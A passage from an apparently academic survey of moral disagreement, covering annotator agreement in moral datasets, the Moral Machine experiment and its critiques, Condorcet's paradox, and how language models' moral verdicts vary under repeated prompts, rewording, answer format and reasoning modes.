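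The paper also reports that some pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more often than the annotators' general strictness would predict. This doesn't prove that there are several valid interpretations, because two people may share a misleading shortcut or have learned from the same examples. The estimates are also uncertain because there were only four annotators. The paper recommends that future studies have more people label the same items repeatedly.

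The model does not represent indeterminate values separately. In one of Chew and colleagues' illustrations of a difficult item, two people judge whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive. Both change their answers and later reject every answer they gave. They might lack the context to recognize sarcasm, or have no settled standard of offensiveness. The model would count either as difficulty of the item.

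### What moral labels add

Most moral datasets have followed the usual design. Scruples, an early one, collected Reddit users' verdicts on one another's personal conflicts. It can show how a community divided over a story, but not whether the same users would have judged it differently a week later.

A more recent dataset helps narrow down the causes of disagreement. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, collected human labels to test whether language models treat demographic groups fairly. Three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas and chose between two actions, first from the dilemma alone and then after reading the negative consequences of each action. They also marked which action would be better for the person described. Their kappa was 0.92 on which action would be better for that person. Their kappa on which action to choose was 0.32 before they read the consequences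 and 0.36 afterwards.

Pairs of annotators agreed about who would benefit in 94 to 98% of dilemmas, but about the decision in only 65 to 69%. People who had skimmed or misunderstood the dilemmas could hardly have agreed so well about who would benefit. The correction for chance doesn't explain the difference between the kappas for the two questions either, since they imply a chance agreement of about 50% on both. Not knowing the consequences also seems to have mattered little, since reading them barely raised agreement, although some annotators may have stuck to their first answer.

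The contrast doesn't show why the annotators disagreed about what to do. They may have had firm but different values, or made more mistakes because the second question was harder. Some of the dilemmas may also have been indeterminate for all three. Once they had read the consequences, two annotators disagreed on 32% of dilemmas on average. If each would reverse their answer on 14% of dilemmas if asked again, as people did with sacrificial dilemmas in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the formula implies that their underlying answers differed on one dilemma in four. That share falls to one in seven if each would reverse on 25%, and to zero if each would reverse on 32%.

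In *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) found still lower agreement in a dataset about Pancasila, the five principles of Indonesia's state ideology. They recruited 185 Indonesians to answer 1,834 questions based on news stories. Five people answered each question, choosing from four options. Kappa ranged from 0.168 for questions about national unity to 0.194 for questions about humanity. If all four options were equally popular, a kappa of 0.19 would mean that two people chose the same option 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

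Supryadi and colleagues say they expected only slight agreement because the questions are subjective. The answer options may also have lowered agreement. They often represented different ways of handling the same conflict, such as enforcing a rule or finding a compromise, so people with similar values could easily choose different ones.

The two studies differed in their questions, number of options and selection of cases, so the lower kappa doesn't show that Indonesians agree with each other less than Shafiei and colleagues' annotators do. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that uneven use of the labels and missing answers also affect agreement figures, and each person in the Indonesian study answered only about 50 of the questions.

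The kidney studies include repeated answers from the same people, so they allow a comparison between how often people disagree with each other and how often they reverse their own choices. On the most evenly split of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, two people would disagree about 50% of the time, and one person would reverse about 20% of the time. This 30-point gap is about three times the one in the hate-speech study and reflects many participants' firm but opposing preferences.

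### What a majority vote discards

Developers often reduce several labels to the most popular one. For the decisions in Shafiei and colleagues' dataset, the pairwise figures show how much this leaves out. A two-to-one split among three people counts as a disagreement in two of the three pairs. The pairs disagreed 96 times in total after reading the consequences, so 48 of the 100 dilemmas had a two-to-one split. A majority label looks the same for those 48 as for the 52 on which everyone agreed. (The fairness test relied on the labels for who would benefit, where only 6 dilemmas were split.)

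The first and third annotators were each outvoted 17 times and the second 14 times, so the disagreement didn't come from one eccentric or careless person. The majority labels alone don't show how often each annotator was outvoted.

Majority voting also makes labels look more stable than individual annotators' judgments are. In the hate-speech study, Abercrombie and colleagues found that the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, while the average annotator's own labels stayed the same for 74.5%. This effect grows with the size of the group. If each person independently chooses A 60% of the time, a majority of five people will choose A 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 people will choose it about 98% of the time. Each person would give different answers 48% of the time when asked twice, but the result of the 101-person vote would rarely change.

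Some developers give more weight to reliable annotators. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores annotators on a combination of self-agreement and agreement with others. This can identify careless work, but it also lowers the score of someone who consistently holds a minority view. An annotator whose judgments change because her values don't settle hard cases scores lower on both measures.

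Recording the share of people who chose each option preserves more information than recording only the winning option. Supryadi and colleagues score a language model by the share of people who chose the same option as the model, so an answer that two out of five people gave still earns partial credit. But the share doesn't show who would answer differently next week. Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels, which lets others see who disagreed with whom. To show who changed their answers, the data must also include each person's repeated answers and when they gave them. If repeating every item costs too much, annotators can repeat a random tenth, which gives an average reversal rate for the dataset, though not for each item.

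## Differences between cultures in the Moral Machine and later studies

Single answers also limit what researchers can learn from comparing countries. The largest such comparison is the Moral Machine, a website where people decided whom a self-driving car should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories. They launched the site in English in June 2016 and later translated it into nine other languages. The site went viral, and its users were visitors who judged as many cases as they liked, not a recruited sample.

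In each dilemma, the car whose brakes have failed can stay on course or swerve. In one, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The user clicks the outcome she prefers.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested each of six attributes twice: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. For age, the site set one to five younger people against the same number of older people of the same genders. In every dilemma, it randomized which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the people were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

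### What an average effect can hide

For each attribute, the researchers calculated the average marginal component effect, which is the probability that users spare characters with the attribute minus the probability that they spare characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. Because the site varied the attributes at random, the researchers could estimate this effect by comparing the two probabilities, with some reweighting for settings that the site showed more often.

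The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect for age was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the probabilities of sparing each group add up to 1, and users must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, or 53% against 47%.

If people in a country spare the younger group in 75% of dilemmas and the older group in 25%, the effect for age there is 0.50. Very different populations could produce this number.

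| Population | Two people disagree about a dilemma | One person reverses when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 75% firmly favour the young and 25% firmly favour the old | 37.5% | 0% |
| Half firmly favour the young and half toss a coin | 37.5% | 25% |
| Everyone picks the young at random 75% of the time | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Everyone goes by the law if only one group is crossing legally, and by age otherwise | 0% | 0% |

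The last row assumes that only one group is crossing legally in half of the dilemmas, and that the younger group is the one crossing legally in half of those. People then spare the young in 50% of the dilemmas where only one group is crossing legally and in 100% of the others, so the average is again 75%. An effect of zero is as ambiguous as an even split in a vote, and could also come from people who ignore the attribute.

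In their supplementary material, Awad and colleagues state that their statistical method also assumes a user would answer a dilemma the same way wherever it came in the session. They checked this by comparing average effects at different points in the session, and the averages were stable. But the averages would also be stable if as many users switched towards sparing the young as switched away from it.

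Awad and colleagues say that a user was extremely unlikely to see the same dilemma twice, so the experiment can't be used to estimate a reversal rate. Some users may have seen repeats by chance, because certain attributes have far fewer possible dilemmas than others. For example, the two age dilemmas in a session are both one-against-one with probability 1/25. They then have the same two characters with probability 1/6 and the same setting with probability 1/18. If the site drew these options with equal probability and didn't screen out duplicates, an age dilemma would repeat in one session in 2,700, or about a thousand of the 2.86 million completed sessions. Researchers could look for these repeats in the public data, although users may have remembered an answer they gave moments earlier.

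### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 users, put the nine effects for each country on a common scale, and grouped countries with similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence.

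The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Users in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers hardly differed between clusters.

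Several of the effects correlated with other facts about a country. Users in individualistic cultures cared more about the number of people saved, and users in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. A country's cultural distance from the United States had a correlation of 0.49 with how far its Moral Machine answers were from American ones. Such correlations would be hard to explain if the differences between countries were only noise.

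These are mostly differences of degree, though, and putting the effects on a common scale can make small ones look large. Suppose the effect for age is 0.4 in one country and 0.6 in another, so that people spare the young 70% and 80% of the time. Two people from different countries will disagree about 38% of age dilemmas. Two people from the same country will disagree about 42% in the first and 32% in the second, an average of 37%. Disagreement is therefore only one percentage point higher between the countries than within them, and nearly all the disagreement, or wavering, is present within each country.

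Estimates for small countries are also imprecise. If 101 users each complete one session, they judge 202 age dilemmas, and the standard error of the effect is about 0.06, almost a third of the difference between the two countries in the example.

### Who answered, and what they couldn't say

Of the users who gave their demographic details, only 27% were women, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on gender, age, income and education. The effects kept the same direction and order of size, except for the small effect of being a passenger or a pedestrian. Reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as an interest in driverless cars. If the site attracted unusual people in one country and more typical people in another, some of the gap between the two countries comes from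 who visited. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what a society prefers.

Another criticism of the Moral Machine, made by Bigman and Gray (2020) in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, is that users couldn't say that a car should treat people equally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program autonomous cars, one attribute at a time. Some had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save the women. Others could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 85% of people would save women when forced to choose but prefer equal treatment when it is available.

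Their values may still settle the question. Someone who wants cars to ignore gender has a definite view about the rule, much like the participants who preferred a coin flip to denying someone a kidney because of one drink a week. Her forced choice may only reflect a tie-breaker, or a bias she wouldn't endorse.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the third option, unlike the other two, didn't mention killing, and that it could just as accurately have said the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a second study, Bigman and Gray had used a more neutral option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The wording affected the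 size of the majorities, but it can't account for these two majorities.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from users who set a slider for each attribute after their session. Users could put a slider in the middle to treat both sides equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians remained. For gender, fitness and two other attributes with weak effects, the most common position was the middle. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

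Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's choices in the dilemmas, and a starting value can pull people's answers towards it, as the social security numbers did in the pricing experiment. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the users who had moved a given slider, but those users may still have stopped too close to where it started.

On age, participants who used the sliders favoured the young, while about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the two methods may measure one stable set of preferences differently, or may elicit "different facets of fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that have not yet settled. The second possibility comes close to value indeterminacy. The side-by-side test for framing effects would help to decide between these explanations if it compared the two kinds of question instead of two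 wordings.

The dilemmas are also unrealistic, as Awad and colleagues admit, because there is no uncertainty about who everyone is or who will die. Later researchers have tried more lifelike methods, including virtual reality in *How does the method change what we measure?* and traffic simulations in *Goodness behind a wheel*. A case with few details also lets people choose whose position to imagine themselves in. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants who took a pedestrian's perspective were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's perspective were the least. The Moral Machine didn't ask users to take either perspective. If users in one country more often imagined themselves in the car, their answers would differ from those elsewhere even if everyone had the same values.

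### The trolley problem in 42 countries

The same website had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem. Switch and Footbridge closely resemble the diverting and pushing cases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five workers, but the body of the one worker on it will stop the trolley. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people who had judged all three.

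In every country, more people endorsed the sacrifice in Switch (country average 81%) than in Loop (72%), and more in Loop than in Footbridge (51%). The gap between Switch and Loop was small and was more uniform among countries with larger samples, so its variation among the smaller samples was probably noise. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among the countries with large samples, which suggests a real cultural difference.

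The shared order applies to countries, not to each person in them. Much of the even split on Footbridge, where the average was 51%, seems to come from people with firm and opposite views rather than from indecision. If people answered by coin toss, the reversal rate would be 50%, but the highest rate for any dilemma in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest was 20%. The comparison is rough because their participants used a rating scale with a neutral midpoint.

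Support for the sacrifice tended to be higher in countries with higher relational mobility, meaning how easily people can form new relationships. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Loop to 0.67 in Switch. The proposed explanation is that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which hurts them more where friends are hard to replace. Most of this pattern came from Asian countries, only about six of which had data. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the study, said it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

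If the explanation is right, people in low-mobility societies may privately approve of the sacrifice and hide it, or social pressure may have changed what they think. In the first case, the difference between countries partly reflects what people are willing to say. The sample was also skewed. The researchers estimate that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

### Replications and reanalyses

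*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* set out to replicate the Moral Machine with more than 12,000 decisions from people in the United States and Denmark. Its seven studies varied factors such as the perspective people took and the complexity of the dilemma. Other researchers have reused the original answers. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) calculates the same nine averages for language models. Reanalyzing the original answers can better describe how people differ, but it can't supply repeated answers, which the original design didn't collect.

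*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) gives each person a separate set of weights and treats these as variations on the norms of a group. This lets the model infer someone's weights from a few answers and represent a country whose citizens are divided. However, unless people answer the same question more than once, it is hard to tell whether an answer that doesn't fit someone's estimated weights is a slip.

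Several researchers have used the Moral Machine data to work out what a whole population would choose. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) built a system from 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million people, about 14 each. The paper could not check the system's choices on these data as it had on artificial voters, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would choose collectively.

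A simpler approach is to average everyone's weights, which *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticizes. Suppose 60% of people give some attribute a weight of +1 and 40% give it −1. The average is +0.2, so the majority wins every dilemma that depends on this attribute. If the minority answers as though its weight were −2, the average becomes −0.2 and the minority wins every time, until the majority exaggerates too. The paper shows that averaging rewards such exaggeration, and that whenever the two groups settle into fixed strategies that neither wants to change, the majority prevails. For a study of indeterminacy, the average of +0.2 is misleading even if everyone is honest, because it looks like a slight preference or a near-tie when nobody is close to indifferent.

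*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters. It fits 24 weights to each country's answers, generates 10,000 random dilemmas, and assigns each country's vote to the outcome its weights score higher. Each country therefore gets a definite verdict on almost every dilemma, even if its citizens are evenly split or have never judged anything like it. This method is convenient for comparing voting rules, but its verdicts are not evidence that a country's values settle those cases.

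### Why cultures might diverge

Some of the differences between cultures are probably real, even if sampling and wording explain part of them. In the Moral Machine, users from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. This difference could have arisen in at least three ways.

Each culture may have its own settled view. People in one country may think that breaking the law weakens someone's claim to be saved, while people in another may think it makes no difference.

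Alternatively, people in both countries may agree that reckless people have a weaker claim but disagree about who is reckless. Awad and colleagues suggest that users in countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of illegal crossing because they are used to seeing people break rules without punishment. Users can infer little about a pedestrian's character from a red signal in the picture if careful people in their country routinely cross on red. The same clusters appeared among users who saw only the pictures and not the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to have caused the differences, although people can also interpret a picture differently.

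Or the values that both countries share may not settle the case. They might require the car to save the larger group but not determine which of two equal groups it should save. People then follow whatever convention they know, such as deference to elders or strict traffic rules, much as people drive on the left in some countries and on the right in others.

Each explanation predicts something different.

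| Explanation | Same people asked again | Everyone receives the same facts | Their own country adopts the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each culture has a settled view | Stable | The gap remains | People object to the rule itself |
| Shared values, different facts or readings | Stable | The gap closes | People object if the rule doesn't fit the facts |
| Shared values leave the case open | Stable if there is a convention, perhaps unstable otherwise | The gap remains | People object only to the trouble of switching |

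Retests are needed but not enough, because a convention can make answers stable even when people's values don't determine them. The other two columns require experiments. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 50% in another spare the lawful pedestrians. Researchers could tell some new participants in both countries that the signal has been stuck on red for a week and everyone in town ignores it. They could tell others that the signal works and almost nobody there crosses on red. If the two countries give nearly the same answers as each other in each version, the original gap came mostly from different assumptions about jaywalkers.

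Asking people whether they would object if their own government adopted the opposite rule, and why, is a better test of convention than asking only whether another country may have a different rule. *The Relativistic Car* explains that moral relativists think an action can be right for one culture and wrong for another when their dominant beliefs differ, while universalists think it must be right for both or wrong for both. A relativist could therefore accept a foreign rule and still have a firm view about the rule at home. Some people may go along with a new rule at home just to conform, so researchers should also ask whether they would vote to change it back.

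Cases too new to have a convention provide another test. People should give stable answers from the start if their culture's values settle such a case, but their answers may change until a rule is established if those values leave it open. Driverless cars were nearly such a case when the Moral Machine ran, and in the manuscript of their 2018 paper Awad and colleagues thought preferences might well change once the cars had killed people. Some change would fit any of the three explanations, since people would also have learned new facts. But if countries with similar values began to give different answers after adopting different rules, convention would be the more likely cause.

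### A group without a ranking

Majority rule gave the kidney committee an answer, but it can fail to rank the options even when every member of a group is certain. Suppose a region must choose one of three rules for driverless cars: save the most people (A), protect pedestrians before passengers (B), or never swerve (C). Its population consists of three equal blocs.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
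|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer A to B, blocs 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each rule loses to another by two to one, so majority voting gives no ranking. This is Condorcet's paradox.

If the region votes on two rules at a time, the order of the votes determines the outcome. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the rule left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. Someone who saw only the final results might conclude that the voters had changed their minds, although none had.

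A model that gives each rule a single score will not show the cycle. Each rule wins one contest and loses one by the same margin, so the best-fitting scores are equal, and the model predicts a 50–50 split for every pair instead of the actual 67–33. A sweetening test would show that the region is not indifferent, though the equal scores make it look so. If a small amendment to A makes everyone prefer it to the original without changing how anyone ranks it against B or C, C still beats the amended rule by two to one.

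If everyone accepts a points system that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the three rules tie exactly. Without such a system, the order of every pair of rules is indeterminate if the region treats all three rankings as admissible, as in the committee's case.

The same two-to-one majorities would appear if there were no blocs and each person picked one of the three rankings at random each time they were asked. A person asked twice about the same pair would then reverse their answer 44% of the time, whereas nobody would do so in the region with three firm blocs.

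## Disagreement within and between language models

A researcher can ask a language model the same moral question hundreds of times in an afternoon. If each request opens a new conversation, the model can't keep its answers consistent by remembering earlier ones. Distinguishing a slight lean from an even split takes about 400 answers, which is practical with a model but not with a person. However, some of the variation in a model's answers has no counterpart in people. To separate the causes, the researcher repeats the identical prompt to measure a noise floor, rewords the case, changes the answer format, and only then compares different models.

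### Ambiguous scenarios and easy controls

Experiments on models, like experiments on people, need easy cases as controls. A common source is MoralChoice, a set of scenarios from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Each scenario offers two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run accident instead of ignoring them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions are wrong in some way. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reprints one in which a driver has severely injured a deer and can either drive away or kill it to end its pain.

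Scherrer and colleagues gave the scenarios to 28 models. Most models chose the commonsense action when the scenario was unambiguous and were uncertain when it was ambiguous. But some models were uncertain even about unambiguous scenarios, sometimes because their answers depended on how the question was asked. Others clearly preferred one action in ambiguous scenarios.

The label "high ambiguity" describes how the designers built a scenario and doesn't show that people's values leave the better action undecided. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* assumes that even in these scenarios one of the two actions is closer to common sense, and many people would surely think it better to end the deer's pain than to drive away. A model that wavers on the deer may be missing an answer most people share.

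The low-ambiguity scenarios are useful for measuring error. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short, unrelated story before each scenario, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Unpleasant stories made four models less likely to choose the action that follows a moral rule. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, whose probability of choosing that action fell by more than 30 percentage points on average in the low-ambiguity scenarios. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too, so the extra text may have confused this model regardless of the story's tone. Across the study's three sets of moral questions, the effects on the much larger GPT-4.1 were often not statistically significant. Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it.

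A foul smell does not justify abandoning an injured person, so these shifts are errors. If the researchers had used only ambiguous scenarios, the same shifts could have been mistaken for a sign of indeterminacy.

### Repeating the identical prompt

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely piece. With two possible answers, the odds at temperature T are the model's original odds raised to the power 1/T. For example, if a model originally gives patient A a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5, the odds at temperature T are 1.5^(1/T).

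| Temperature | Probability of choosing A | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 39% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The model's assessment of the patients is the same in every row, so a noise floor of zero may mean only that the researcher set the temperature to zero. When the software provides the probabilities, it is better to read them directly, as Shaw and colleagues did, and to average over both orders of the options.

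Even the original 60% is open to interpretation. The model learned from text by many authors, and 60% of those who discuss such cases might firmly favour A. Asking each person the same question repeatedly separates disagreement between people from wavering within one person, but a model's repeated answers can mix the two.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports one of the larger experiments with repeated prompts. It used 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users judge one another's personal conflicts, and took only posts from early 2025 to limit overlap with the models' training data. The study tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which came out in 2024 and early 2025 and were already old when the study appeared in March 2026. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one,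 or give no verdict.

Every model judged each dilemma three times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.4. The three verdicts were not all the same in 3.9% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with the other two models in between. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call this rate the noise floor, but it is higher than the reversal rate between two answers because three answers have more chances to differ. If the three answers never include more than two different verdicts, the reversal rate is two thirds as high, or about 2.6% to 8.9% across the four models.

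They also had each model judge 200 of the dilemmas 15 times and measured the spread of its verdicts by normalized entropy:

NE = −(1/log 5) × Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers giving each of the five verdicts. The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all five. For example, twelve answers for one verdict and three for another give 0.31. The averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3, so most dilemmas produced little or no variation.

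### Rewording the case

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva next had another model edit the dilemmas. Some edits were superficial, such as removing a sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Others changed the point of view, either by retelling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person but removing the forum's jargon. Two reviewers checked 100 edited dilemmas, covering all types of edit, and agreed that every one kept its central conflict.

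Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, and changes in point of view changed 24.3%. The researchers conclude that the first figure falls largely within the noise floor, which averages 8.3%. But the two figures are not directly comparable. The noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three runs of the original prompt did not all give the same verdict, while a flip was counted when one new verdict differed from the most common of those three. If a model rarely departs from its usual verdict, repeating the original prompt would produce about a third as many flips as there are dilemmas without a unanimous verdict. If it instead chooses at random between two verdicts on a few dilemmas, the ratio is two thirds (50% compared with 75%). Noise alone would therefore be expected to change about 2.8% to 5.5% of verdicts.

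| Model | Three verdicts not unanimous | Flips expected from noise | Flips after surface edits | Flips after new point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

Surface edits therefore had a small effect beyond noise on GPT-4.1 and Claude, but noise could account for all of their apparent effect on DeepSeek.

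The effect of point of view is far too large to be noise, but it isn't clearly an error. A careful human judge might trust a third-person story more because it reads like a neutral report, while a first-person story is one side's account of a quarrel. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that changing the point of view can subtly change who seems responsible.

A third group of edits, which added remarks about blame, changed 10.8% of verdicts. In one dilemma, a man tries to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea and then asks whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed no one. When he instead ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. His behaviour towards her was the same, but his confidence might count as evidence about his character, so the new verdict could be a response to new information.

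Across all the edits, verdicts that blamed no one changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. An edit was also more likely to change a model's verdict on dilemmas where its verdicts varied more under an identical prompt. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71. The researchers took the reference verdict and the entropy, which measures this variation, from different runs, avoiding the circularity in some of the kidney analyses. As in people, though, this pattern could come from near-ties as easily as from open questions.

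### Changing the answer format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's usual prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. They also tried asking for the explanation first, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions. On 100 unedited dilemmas, each of these changes altered nearly 23% of verdicts. In a larger sample of 1,200 edited and unedited texts, verdicts from these formats agreed only 67.6% of the time, a kappa of 0.55.

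When the model saw only the dilemma, without any instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. This figure calls for more caution because another model had to infer each verdict from free-form advice. When two people did the same for 100 responses, they agreed on only 66%, although the sample deliberately included many ambiguous ones. In 21% of cases, the advice contained no verdict at all, which doesn't show a reversed judgment, since the model hadn't been asked who was to blame.

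The researchers conclude that format matters more than anything else they varied, but their sample exaggerates the difference. They selected equal numbers of dilemmas for each of four verdicts, so verdicts against the other party, the most stable kind, made up only a quarter of the sample, compared with 56% of the original judgments. A fair comparison would measure the noise floor and the effect of surface edits on the same 1,200 texts.

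Four models that write out their reasoning before answering still changed 19.4% of verdicts. In the three whose reasoning was visible, verdicts agreed across formats 38% of the time when the model rechecked under all three formats, compared with 76% when it never rechecked. Like slow answers in the kidney studies, rechecking indicates that a case is difficult but not why.

### Comparing different models

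After these checks, the researcher can compare several models' verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times with its reasoning mode off (or at its lowest setting) and three times with it on. The majority answer in each mode counted as the model's verdict.

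Overall agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. Without reasoning, all the models agreed on 79 scenarios. Alpha was only 0.08 on the other 21, which included pushing someone in front of a trolley, harmless violations of taboos, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, and editing the genes of embryos. Philosophers also disagree about many of these cases.

The word "disputed" can suggest a deeper division than there was, because only one of the five models dissented in most of the 21 disputed scenarios. The models form ten pairs, of which six agree when one model dissents and four agree when the models split three to two. An average of 5.4 pairs agreed per scenario, which means that 15 scenarios had a single dissenter and 6 had a three-to-two split.

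With reasoning on, alpha for the disputed scenarios rose to 0.23 and the average number of agreeing pairs to 6.7. Part of this rise may be regression to the mean, because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement without reasoning. Suppose four models always call an action permissible and the fifth is equally likely to go either way. In the first round, half of such cases will look disputed, with six agreeing pairs, and half will look unanimous, with ten. If the researcher repeats the experiment unchanged, both groups will average eight, so agreement will seem to rise in the disputed cases and fall in the unanimous ones.

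The results fit this pattern, since alpha on the 79 unanimous scenarios fell from 1.00 to 0.95. No model's answers varied between repeats on more than 7 of the 100 scenarios, which limits how much chance could contribute, but a few scenarios matter in a set of 21. The change in alpha is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.36. A researcher could avoid the problem by selecting the disputed scenarios from one round without reasoning, then comparing two new rounds, one with reasoning and one without.

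Reasoning modes also differ between companies. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer and Qwen used 2,639, so turning reasoning on was a very different treatment for the two models. In every model, reasoning changed the ethical theory that the model named as its basis more often (9 to 19% of scenarios) than it changed the verdict (1 to 9%). Researchers who ask models for reasons should therefore measure a noise floor for the reasons too.

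### Finding gaps in a written specification

Disagreement between models can reveal where written instructions are unclear. Developers train models partly on specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated over 410,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, someone asks for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50%.

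Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI answered. For both values in a request, another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on request x among a set of models M is the larger of two standard deviations:

D(x, M) = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

Zhang and colleagues counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more between models' scores as high disagreement. Twelve models reach exactly 1.5 if six score 6 and six score 3. Among five models, one outlier can be enough, since scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 give 1.6.

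Three models then judged whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests with high disagreement among the five |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

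Zhang and colleagues argue that when models' answers differ widely, at least one should be acceptable under a clear specification, so if all five models fail, the specification is probably at fault. All five failed on 1.1% of random requests and 5.1% of high-disagreement ones, but this supports the argument only weakly. Most of the rise reflects more failures of every kind, because among requests where at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% of the random requests and 6.2% of the high-disagreement ones. Agreement among the judges was also limited, with a kappa of only 0.42. Zhang and colleagues found better evidence by reading the failed cases, which revealed principles in the specification that directly contradict each other.

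On 17.9% of the high-disagreement requests, the five models gave very different answers and the specification permitted all of them. These cases are more like value indeterminacy, because the kidney volunteer's values similarly permit a range of weights.

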